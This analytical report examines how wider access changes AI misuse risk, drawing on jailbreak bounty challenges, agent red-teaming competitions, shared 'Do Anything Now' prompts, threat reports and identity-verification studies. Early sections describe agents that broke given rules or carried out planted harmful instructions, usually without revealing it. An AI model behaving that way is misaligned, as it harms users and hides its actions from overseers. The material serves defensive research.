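| First agent competition, 22 models | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | An agent broke a rule it had been given |
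| Follow-up, 13 models | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | An agent carried out a planted harmful instruction, usually without revealing it |

The two Claude tests provide very little evidence about the effect of crowd size, even though the public defeated the safeguard and a smaller, selected group did not. The private testers put in more hours than the public, but even at the public's rate of one universal evasion per 3,700 hours, they would have had a 28% chance of finding none. They also faced a much stricter system. According to Sharma and colleagues, the private prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, while the newer design raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

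The timing of successes in Anthropic's public challenge suggests that attackers learned as they went. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did so in the last two. If a success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in those two days would have been less than 1%. Participants had to work through the levels in order, which explains part of the delay, and Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. Anthropic also points out that the challenge helped attackers by grading their attempts automatically and immediately, and by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker with no expertise might have to try out the model's instructions to learn whether they were any good.

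About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first agent competition and 3.2% in the follow-up, more than 2,000 times the rate for clearing Anthropic's public challenge. Getting an agent to break one of its rules is far easier than getting past classifiers built to guard one narrow subject, so a value of s means little unless the task and safeguard are specified. The first competition had four times as many participants as the second, yet the success rates were almost the same. The models and scenarios differed, but this is roughly what we would expect if more people mostly means more attempts, each about as likely to succeed as before.

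The follow-up provides better evidence on that point, because Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each model. Successes rose roughly in a straight line, as they should if s is constant. The slopes ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 140 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would need more attempts, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

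Some of the lines also had sudden steeper stretches, several of them between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found something effective and were reusing it. For two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, the sharp bends coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely with only minor changes. The largest family of near-identical attacks had 63 members, all submitted by one participant, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A random tenth of the competitors would have excluded that person nine times out of ten. This is one way a large crowd can outperform a small one even if its average member is no better.

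Still, a few experts can find evasions that a larger group misses. No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal evasion for the third of the four systems described by Cunningham and colleagues, but experts working outside the bounty found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. The newest system held up better, with one serious evasion in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That result is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because if the newest system were exactly as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would still turn up no more than one serious evasion about 12% of the time.

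Developers now repeat these competitions regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists a three-week public bounty with larger prizes and further Gray Swan rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The organisers of the 2025 follow-up gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models. A company that runs such events gets some of the benefit of a large crowd before hostile users do.

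### How one success becomes many

In the repetition formula, every attacker has to find their own evasion. Sharing is a separate mechanism, because a reusable evasion also works for people who could never have found it themselves.

The best-known figures on how people share content despite an active safeguard come from Facebook. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on the site. Facebook vice president Chris Sonderby (2019) reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 in total before Facebook took it down. In the next 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared, according to the statement quoted in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures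 About the Christchurch Shooting*.

That makes about 375 removed copies for every view of the original. Removing the original did little to stop the spread because somebody had put a copy on a file-sharing site and posted the link on 8chan, an anonymous message board, before Facebook knew about the video. The company's filter caught at most 80% of the uploads, since the total leaves out any copies that Facebook missed that day. That rate would be useful against a thousand uploads, but with 1.5 million, hundreds of thousands got through.

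Facebook had trouble finding copies of a video it already had because the copies varied. That task ought to be easier than recognising a new kind of attack on a chatbot. Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through an industry database. Sonderby wrote that screen recordings and some other variants were harder to detect, so the company also began matching the sound. Many of these versions may have been accidents of recording, but not all. Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* quotes Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of product management, blaming "a core community of bad actors" who kept editing and re-uploading the video to defeat detection. The number of people involved is unknown because Facebook counted videos, not uploaders. Its total later reached 4.5 million, according to the Tech Transparency Project's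 *Broken Promises*, although that figure covers all content related to the attack.

Evasions of chatbots spread in a similar way in their first year, but on a much smaller scale. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as attempts to get past a model's safeguards, shared by 803 accounts. Most of the accounts, 632 (79%), shared such a prompt only once. Another 28 accounts shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Those 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts but shared about 250 of the prompts, or very roughly 18%. The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days.

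The study also sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar texts, which it called "communities". About nine in ten were small. On average, the small clusters came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts, appeared in seven places and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues think that people passed on and adapted the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. A crowd can therefore find effective prompts even if most contributors add only one weak idea, because its members together test the ideas and spread the few good ones.

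One successful prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. The researchers ran their main tests on fixed early versions of the models, so the results don't show whether it worked on the public service for all that time. When they tested a new version of ChatGPT from November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, though modified versions of the most effective ones still worked well. Some Discord users also asked one another to keep such prompts off public sites to avoid detection, and one cluster of prompts that began there took 142 days to reach Reddit.

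An evasion that works on one model can also work on others. In the follow-up agent competition, 44 of the attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks taken from successes against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same general pattern in the earlier competition, with especially similar weaknesses in models from the same developer, and warned of correlated failures across different AI systems. The users of one service may therefore find evasions that also work on another.

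### What sharing and patching do to the total harm

A simple model shows how sharing evasions changes the effect of scale. Let n be the number of adversaries (N × m in the earlier formula). Each adversary finds reusable evasions at an average rate of r per day, at random times and independently of the others. Everyone hears of each one immediately, and the provider fixes it T days after its discovery.

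Together the adversaries find nr evasions a day, or nrT on average in any period of T days. When independent events happen at random times and a period contains x of them on average, the chance that it contains none is exp(−x). An evasion is live today only if somebody has found one in the last T days, so the share of time with at least one live evasion is

**1 − exp(−nrT)**

If r = 0.00001 and T = 3, a single adversary would need about 274 years on average to find an evasion, so each one alone is nearly harmless. With 100 adversaries, at least one evasion is live 0.3% of the time. That rises to 26% with 10,000 adversaries and nearly 100% with a million, who find ten new evasions a day.

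The harm depends on how many people can use an evasion while it lasts as well as on how often one is live. If each adversary with a working evasion does an amount of harm h per day, the average daily harm is

**h × n × (1 − exp(−nrT))**

When nrT is small, 1 − exp(−nrT) is almost equal to nrT, so the harm is close to h × rT × n². Doubling the number of adversaries then doubles both the time an evasion is available and the number of people who can use it, so the harm quadruples. Once an evasion is available nearly all the time, further growth only adds users, and harm rises in proportion to n. The change comes at around n = 1/(rT), which is about 33,000 adversaries in this example.

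| Adversaries (n) | Time with a live evasion, T = 3 days | Average number able to use one, T = 3 days | Average number able to use one, T = 0.3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 2,600 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 95,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 1 million | 950,000 |

If fixes come after three days, increasing the number of adversaries from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the harm by almost 100, while increasing it from 100,000 to a million multiplies the harm by only about 10.5.

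The last column shows the effect of patching ten times faster, in about seven hours. With up to 10,000 adversaries, this cuts the harm by nearly 90%. With a million, it cuts the harm by only 5%, because a new evasion nearly always appears before the provider has fixed the last one. To keep the share of time with a live evasion constant, the provider has to shorten T by the same factor that n grows. Keeping that share at 26% with a million adversaries would mean fixing each evasion within 43 minutes of its discovery, including the time it takes to notice it. At this value of r, the daily patches that some safety plans assume would be fast enough for a small service but far too slow for a very large one.

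The value of r is a guess, and the position of the curve depends heavily on it. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people produced one universal evasion in seven days, or about 0.0004 per person per day, some 40 times the rate in the example. At that rate, it would take roughly 240 adversaries to reach the 26% mark instead of 10,000. However, the participants had volunteered, were competing for prizes and had a grader to help them, and one success is a very weak basis for estimating a rate. A typical misuser probably does far worse. The rate can also fall over time if every fix makes the next evasion harder to find, or rise if attackers build on one another's work.

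The assumption that everyone hears of an evasion immediately matters even more. If a million adversaries never shared evasions, an average of 30 would have a working one on any day. If they shared only within closed groups of 100, about 3,000 would. If they shared openly, all million would. The n² stage therefore requires attackers who share evasions, since the harm from isolated attackers grows only in proportion to n. But providers can read public forums too, so an evasion shared openly may last days while one kept within a private group lasts months. The Discord users who asked others to keep quiet were giving up reach for a longer T. In the model, a group of 100 whose evasions last 300 days has one available 26% of the time, the same as 10,000 open sharers whose evasions last three days.

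Sharing also weakens the protection that a small service gets from its size. The invented verified service described earlier has one attacker on average, and the open service has 10,000. If the verified service's attacker had to rely on their own discoveries, they would have a live evasion 0.003% of the time at T = 3. But if both services run the same model behind the same safeguards, that attacker can use evasions found on the open service, and the figure rises to 26%. The total harm on the verified service still stays small, because it has only one attacker, unless that person is unusually capable.

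## How the skill of adversaries changes as access widens

Opening a model to more people can lower the average skill of its adversaries while raising the skill of the best one. When a tool is new and awkward to use, many of the people who try to misuse it are specialists or keen hobbyists. Once it becomes a free app, petty fraudsters and bored teenagers join them and lower the average. But the specialists remain, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally skilled. The provider has to plan for both the typical adversary and the best one, because simple filters may stop most adversaries, but the best one may keep a team of investigators busy for weeks.

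### The best of a larger crowd

Suppose each adversary's skill is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits people's heights and many test scores. Statisticians measure its spread in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The most skilled of 100 adversaries will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Increasing the number of adversaries to 10,000 adds about 1.3, and increasing it to a million adds only another 1.0, because extreme values are so rare under a bell curve.

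Other quantities, such as wealth, have a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more common. If skill followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, the share of adversaries with skill above x would be 1/x². One in 100 would be above 10, and one in 10,000 would be above 100. The skill of the best of n adversaries would grow in proportion to √n, so each hundredfold increase in their number would multiply it by about ten.

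| Number of adversaries | Expected best, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best, Pareto distribution (multiples of the average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 890 |

It is unclear how skill is distributed among real adversaries. Their scores on a test of hacking knowledge might be roughly normally distributed, but the damage they do probably has a heavier tail, because one good piece of malware can work on thousands of machines.

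Both columns rely on the assumption that newcomers come from the same skill distribution as the earlier adversaries. If they do, every adversary is equally likely to be the most skilled, whatever the shape of the distribution. When 9,900 newcomers join 100 early adversaries, there is a 99% chance that the most skilled is a newcomer.

Newcomers who are less skilled on average can still raise the skill of the best adversary. Suppose a million newcomers join the first 100 adversaries, with the same spread of skill but a mean one standard deviation lower. The average falls by almost one standard deviation, but the best adversary's skill rises from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the early group's mean. If the newcomers' mean were three standard deviations lower, the best of the million would be only 1.9 standard deviations above the early group's mean, and it would take about 30 million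 newcomers to match the best of the original 100.

### Adversaries who come by choice

The random-draw model works badly for the most skilled groups. An intelligence agency opens an account when a chatbot becomes useful to it, possibly on launch day, regardless of how many other people use it. If the world has 30 such groups and all of them sign up in the first week, growth from 10,000 users to 100 million adds only weaker adversaries, and the best adversary is no more skilled than before.

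OpenAI's reports on misuse fit this account only loosely. The series that includes *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, began about two and a half years earlier by covering state-affiliated groups. ChatGPT already had a mass audience by then, so the order of the reports can't show whether those groups began misusing it before amateurs did.

Safeguards also raise the average skill of the adversaries who remain. If 10,000 attackers have normally distributed skill and a safeguard stops everyone less than two standard deviations above the mean, about 230 remain, and their average skill is 2.4 standard deviations above the original mean. The most skilled attacker, at 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, is unaffected. The provider would see the typical attacker become far more skilled, but only because the safeguard had stopped the less skilled 98%.

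An identity check could have a similar effect. The hypothetical verified service has one attacker on average, but it would be a mistake to treat that person as a random member of the public, because an outsider who gets past the check may be unusually determined or well funded. An insider may have no special skill, like the students who used a valid password to disrupt Zoom lessons.

### Full-time attackers on Facebook

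By 2011 Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and faced professional attackers. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes them as well-funded, with full-time skilled labour and access to global networks of infected computers. They could use the social network to gather personal information and to quickly spread messages that people trusted because they seemed to come from friends. By March of that year, Facebook's defences were running 25 billion checks a day.

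The three Facebook engineers divided the contest into a cycle of four phases:

- **Attack:** The attack is under way and Facebook hasn't noticed it.
- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed but is still preparing its response.
- **Defense:** The response works and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
- **Mutate:** The attacker has realised and is changing method, after which the cycle starts again.

Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker is doing damage, and to lengthen the others. Speed mattered more than accuracy. In one phishing campaign, attackers sent messages from stolen accounts to steal more accounts, and the volume grew until Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would rather use a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait until tomorrow for one with a 1% rate, when the attack affects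 100,000.

The cycle of attack and defense tends to drive out amateurs. Early phishers sent repetitive messages that Facebook could filter easily. When they disguised the text, Facebook turned to signals that were harder to change, and the attackers then needed networks of hijacked computers. Someone with a simple script could have sent the early messages but would have struggled to get such a network. This account is good evidence that a large platform had professional attackers, but weaker evidence that growth brought them, because Stein and colleagues didn't measure who was attacking Facebook when it was small.

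Attackers may invest more as a network grows, because a scam that catches almost nobody on a small forum can earn enough on a huge network to pay for a gang with staff. Stein and colleagues wanted to discourage that investment by making attacks unprofitable. They noted that catching a fake account early reduces how much an attacker can rationally invest.

Research on spam and other internet crime shows how that investment leads to a division of labour. In an example from Google (2015), all the revenue came from people buying counterfeit products, and it supported an infrastructure of other criminal services. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) called this underground economy "a loose federation of specialists". A new criminal can assemble an operation from dozens of components that others sell.

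Adversaries who trade with each other can do things that almost none of them could do alone. Suppose that a fraud requires malware, convincing messages and money laundering, and that one adversary in 100 is good enough at each task. If the three abilities are independent, only one person in a million can do everything. A crowd of 500 has a 0.05% chance of including such a person but a 98% chance of including at least one specialist for each task. As the crowd grows, it can therefore mount more capable operations even if its most skilled member is no better than before.

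The same market helps beginners. According to *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, aspiring criminals face lower entry barriers because they can outsource work to specialised suppliers. Huang and colleagues saw an opportunity for defenders, who may be able to stop many operations by disrupting the few kinds of service those operations depend on.

### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

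The most detailed public data on the skill of AI misusers come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts documented well enough to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, so it wasn't random. It was also tiny compared with the roughly two million accounts that Anthropic banned for all reasons in 2025.

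Most of these attackers used Claude for preparation. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The typical attacker used Claude for 16 different techniques. Guru and colleagues write that this range might have indicated a mature and well-resourced operation five years ago.

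Guru and colleagues gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of attackers with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They report that more people with low or moderate skill were asking for help with live operations, when previously they would have asked only for help with preparation.

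That increase could have occurred without attackers becoming more skilled. Anthropic may have become better at detecting serious attackers, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also improved during the year, and the score includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who had learned nothing could have scored higher in the second half.

Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other components of the score, accounting for about 8% of their variation. The correlation might be stronger among all attackers, since this sample left out those Anthropic didn't catch or couldn't describe in detail.

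The attacker with the maximum score of 100 was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company exposed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk attackers did, but its software let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues conclude that "orchestration" has replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk attackers. That seems too strong, because building such software in 2025 itself took technical skill. Their argument will be more convincing if beginners can get the same software ready-made.

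### States and criminals in the companies' threat reports

OpenAI's and Google's 2026 reports describe misuse by many organisations with staff and budgets. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The status reports indicated that the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A count of banned accounts could include this entire effort as a single misuser.

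OpenAI also banned a romance-scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Some workers in Cambodia told ChatGPT what their job was, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The network was strong in organisation and sales, which a test of technical skill would not measure.

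Well-resourced adversaries don't always achieve much. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that had its own fake expert institute and "sovereignty" index but apparently reached small audiences. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that another Russian operation created a research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who seem not to have known whom they were working for.

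Google found a similar mix of adversaries, which also included private companies. In February, Google (2026) reported that companies around the world frequently tried to extract its models, a form of corporate espionage. Claude has faced comparable campaigns. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) identified the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals behind it planned to use it on a mass scale, although Google may have stopped them in time.

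Seven months earlier, OpenAI had seen no evidence that attackers were using its models to create novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google's discovery doesn't contradict that, because Google didn't know which model the criminals had used, though it believed they hadn't used its own model, Gemini.

By September the gap between criminals and states seemed to be narrowing. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes how the group TeamPCP used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Google thinks AI lets such groups work at a scale more typical of state-backed ones. It also cited state-linked users of AI, including groups from China, Iran and North Korea.

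Attackers can work faster without becoming more skilled. Mancini (2026) reported in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November that the latest autonomous attacks exploited unfixed problems with more speed and scale but didn't rely on "groundbreaking methods".

### Who is missing from the reports

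All these accounts describe only adversaries whom somebody caught and a company chose to write about. They can understate the share of professionals if professionals are harder to catch, or overstate it if companies are more likely to write about them. Suppose a service has 1,000 amateur adversaries and 10 professionals, and the provider catches 90% of the amateurs but only 30% of the professionals. It bans 900 amateurs and three professionals, so professionals make up 0.3% of the bans but 1% of the adversaries. If the provider then publishes ten case studies and includes all three professionals, they make up 30% of its report.

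Amateurs may be common but seldom appear in published cases because they are less interesting to write about. We also can't tell from the reports who the most skilled adversary is, because that adversary may not have been caught. The most skilled groups can also avoid a provider's monitoring by running models on their own computers, as the Chinese operation did for some of its work.

Evidence from outside the AI companies' own services helps a little. Google's May report also drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Mandiant can find attackers who never used Gemini by investigating their victims, but it misses attacks that no victim noticed. Researchers can also study criminals where they meet. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which used large datasets from the cybercrime underground, found that people there weren't widely using AI to get past the skill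 barrier. "Vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it, had become common in 2026 but worked well only for people who already had skills. Beginners could already get ready-made tools, and many valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

### Whether AI makes weak adversaries stronger

So far, wider access has changed who the adversaries are. A capable model could also change what each adversary can do, even if no new ones appear.

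Experiments suggest that beginners can do more than the underground study indicates. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a live contest in which participants solved security puzzles with AI. People who knew little about such contests but were expert users of AI achieved competitive scores, while people with intermediate contest skills and little AI experience solved few of the puzzles. Novices also tended to write poor prompts and repeat them in the hope of a better answer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novice learning, found that an AI agent gave structure to the work, which made it easier to start.

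These results don't necessarily conflict with the findings from the underground. Contestants get a legal, well-defined puzzle designed to be solvable, whereas criminals have to find a victim, avoid the police and turn access into money. The results also suggest that skill with AI can partly replace skill in security, so "beginner" may be too broad a category.

In biology, too, users can get less from a model than it is capable of. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed novices without it on computer-based tasks. But on many of the tests they did worse than the AI by itself, perhaps partly because they didn't rely on it enough.

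How an AI model changes a threat model depends on which attackers it helps most. Suppose the AI model can do everything an attacker two standard deviations above the mean can do, and anyone can use it to the full. Of 10,000 attackers, the number able to work at that level rises from about 230 to all 10,000, but the best attacker is still 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the AI model mainly helps people who are already skilled, the best attacker improves and most others improve little. The underground study fits the second pattern better, while Anthropic's finding about less skilled people in live operations points towards the first.

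The studies of novices and of the underground date from February and March 2026, and newer models can do more without help. An agent that completes a task by itself also gives its user fewer chances to hinder it. Guru and colleagues already describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. If anyone could use such a model to its full ability, the number of people with access would matter much more than how skilled the best of them are.

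## Whether people misbehave less when they can be identified

An identity check could lower m, the share of users who attempt misuse, by deterring some people who would have misused an anonymous service and driving others away. Departures alone can reduce m a good deal. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 users attempt misuse, and a new identity check drives away 50 of them along with 2,000 honest users. Then m falls from 1% to 0.63%, although nobody who stayed behaves differently. The 50 who left may be attempting the same misuse on another service.

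### Disinhibition and deterrence

Many people feel less restrained online, an effect called disinhibition. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, the psychologist John Suler (2004) argued that it leads some people to confide secrets or show unusual kindness, and others to make threats or explore places they would never visit in person. Suler listed six causes. Anonymity lets people separate what they do online from the rest of their lives. They can't see each other's disapproval, and slow replies mean they don't face an immediate reaction. Written messages can feel like a voice inside the reader's own head, and online life can feel like a game with its own rules. Authority figures are also less intimidating without their usual dress and surroundings.

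An identity check directly removes only anonymity. Suler thought invisibility loosened restraint even among people who knew one another's names, so a verified user alone at a keyboard may still be disinhibited. AURA Lab's *Online Disinhibition Effect* points out that Suler's theory came from observing chat rooms, email and online communities, not from a controlled experiment. Anonymity is hard to study by observation because it usually comes with invisibility and a lack of eye contact. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak separated the three in a 2012 experiment.

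Deterrence is a simpler idea: people hold back when they expect misbehaviour to cost them more than it is worth. What counts is the chance of punishment as they perceive it, so an identity check that users have forgotten deters nobody. That chance has three parts:

**chance of punishment = chance of detection × chance of identification if detected × chance of punishment if identified**

An identity check mainly raises the perceived chance that the provider can name a user whose misuse it has noticed. Suppose a user believes that the provider notices one misuse in five, can name half the people it notices, and gets one in ten of those punished. The perceived chance of punishment is then 1%, and a perfect identity check would raise it only to 2%. If the user believes that people the provider can name are never punished, the perceived chance is zero with or without the check.

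### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their public boards. The rule first covered portals and user-content sites with 300,000 daily users and news sites with 200,000. In 2009 the government extended it to any site with more than 100,000 daily users, and by 2010 it covered 167 sites, according to *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*, the 2012 Constitutional Court of Korea ruling that ended it. Sites usually checked a name and national registration number through a credit agency. They did not have to show the name to other users, and most displayed only a nickname. The rule is therefore the closest precedent for a chatbot provider that knows its customers' legal names.

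Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), compared a political forum on a leading portal, where people used nicknames, with a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. They counted the posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the previous summer, when no law had changed.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before, 2007 | 60 days after, 2007 | 60 days before, 2006 | 60 days after, 2006 |
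|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

The share fell by 28% on the nickname forum and hardly changed on the real-name forum, where users had already given up their anonymity. We would expect this pattern if being identifiable made people more careful. However, the real-name forum's share had fallen by 25% in the summer of 2006 without any new law, so swings of this size can happen for other reasons. Slanderous expressions also became rarer on the nickname forum. The paper's totals show a fall from 31% of posts to 23%, but its counts imply that the second figure should be about 28%.

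It is also doubtful that the same people began to behave better. Cho and Kim identified 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, and 32% of them swore again in the month after it. By comparison, 30% of the 378 people who had sworn in July 2006 did so again the following month. This test is crude because it would count someone who went from ten offensive posts to one as unchanged. More people also left the forum, as 31% of those who had posted there in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. Newcomers largely replaced them, so part of the improvement may have come from a change in who was posting.

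Most large Korean sites were already checking identities at sign-up before 2007, and members who had passed a check didn't need to do anything when the law took effect. If the nickname forum was one of those sites, its operators knew no more about existing members in August than in June, and only the members' awareness that the authorities could trace them had changed. Online libel carried up to three years in prison, and publicity around the law may have made that threat feel more real. This would fit deterrence well, because deterrence requires a change only in the perceived chance of punishment.

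A study by the Korea Communications Commission, the government regulator, found that the rule had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). If that means 0.9 percentage points, the result is closer than it looks to Cho and Kim's, a fall of only 1.45 points.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. The judges accepted that a reminder of possible punishment would make people more careful, but they found no evidence in the regulator's research that insulting or defamatory posts had become significantly rarer. They noted that users could move to foreign websites, and that an offender could pass the check with someone else's name and number. Investigators could already trace many people by internet address. The court thought that enforcing existing laws properly would deter people better than checking everyone's identity. In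 effect, this means making punishment more likely for offenders who can be identified. In 2022 the court upheld a similar rule for public institutions' own online boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

### When wikis began to require accounts

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom) that had let people edit without an account and then suddenly began to require one. They used data from the eight weeks before and after the change to estimate how much editing changed at the moment the requirement began, allowing for each wiki's own trend. They classed an edit as low quality if another user later reversed it completely.

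On a typical wiki, reversed edits fell from 44 a week to 10 (77%), and other edits fell from 617 to 409 (34%). The share of edits that were reversed therefore fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, but the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided.

Contributors needed only a pseudonym to create an account, so they did not have to give their legal names. Requiring an account added a little effort and gave each contributor a lasting username. The study is therefore good evidence that a small obstacle can deter many casual vandals, but weaker evidence about the effect of fear of being identified.

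Edits also fell among people who already had accounts, although they were as identifiable as before. The estimates imply that their reversed edits dropped by about 55% and their surviving edits by about 37%. Something other than identifiability must have caused these declines. Hill and Shaw think that edits by unregistered visitors, even poor ones, prompt regular editors to do more. If so, the 77% drop overstates how much the account requirement reduced people's willingness to misbehave.

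The study may also have counted some vandalism as good work because nobody reversed it. People without accounts had made 7.5% of the edits that reversed other edits, and the wikis then shut them out. The wikis' administrators had requested the change or at least agreed to it, so these communities may have differed from others. Hill and Shaw don't claim that the results apply to wikis that never made the change.

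### Named people who misbehave anyway

On a German petition site, commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from 2010 to 2013. They searched for 1,481 words expressing insults, swearing or disgust, and found at least one in about a fifth of the comments. About 29% of commenters chose to hide their names from the public. After adjusting for comment length and many other factors, these commenters scored about 2% lower on the study's measure of aggression.

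Rost and colleagues explain this by pointing out that many commenters were attacking politicians, companies or officials who they thought had behaved badly. Someone who feels morally right has little reason to hide, and a signed accusation carries more weight with other readers. The gap between named and anonymous commenters was wider in heated debates, in petitions about scandals, and among people who wrote about fairness.

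The effect is small, and people chose whether to show their names. Those who were proudest of their anger may have been the most willing to put their names to it. If so, forcing the others to show their names would not have made them angrier. Everyone who signed a petition also had to give the organiser a name and address, so nobody in the study was fully anonymous. It compares people whose names the public could see with people whose names only the organiser held.

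After England lost the final of the Euro 2020 football tournament in July 2021, Twitter users racially abused three players who had missed penalties. Twitter removed 1,622 tweets during the match and the next 24 hours. According to its report *Combatting online racist abuse* (2021), 99% of the accounts the company permanently suspended over the tournament had "identifiable" owners. Twitter concluded that identity verification would probably not have prevented the abuse.

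The 99% figure for suspended users doesn't show whether identifiable people were more or less likely to post abuse, because Twitter gave no matching figure for its other users. If 99% of all accounts were identifiable, Twitter was suspending identifiable and unidentifiable users at the same rate. If only 90% were, it was suspending identifiable users at 11 times the rate of the rest. If 99.9% were, it was suspending them at about a tenth of the rate. Twitter also didn't define "identifiable", which might have meant only that an account had a working phone number or email address. The figure does show that nearly all of the people Twitter suspended had posted abuse despite being identifiable to the company, in whatever sense it meant.

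The abusers may not have expected any consequences. BusinessGhana's *Social media abuse* reports that police arrested 11 people over racist posts after the final, and that almost four times as many of the criminal comments came from overseas as from the UK. Twitter removed 2,087 abusive tweets up to 14 July, or about 190 for every arrest. The comparison is rough because the arrests were not only for tweets and one person can post many. But an abuser abroad could reasonably have thought the British police were no threat, whatever details Twitter held.

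### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in who could see people's names. In Korea, the website or its checking agency held the name, while people signing on the petition site chose whether other readers could see it too. The results don't conflict, because the Korean results concern the fear of being traced and the petition results concern how people behave in front of an audience. Rost and colleagues think their findings carry over to other kinds of anonymity, but that is doubtful because the organiser had everyone's address.

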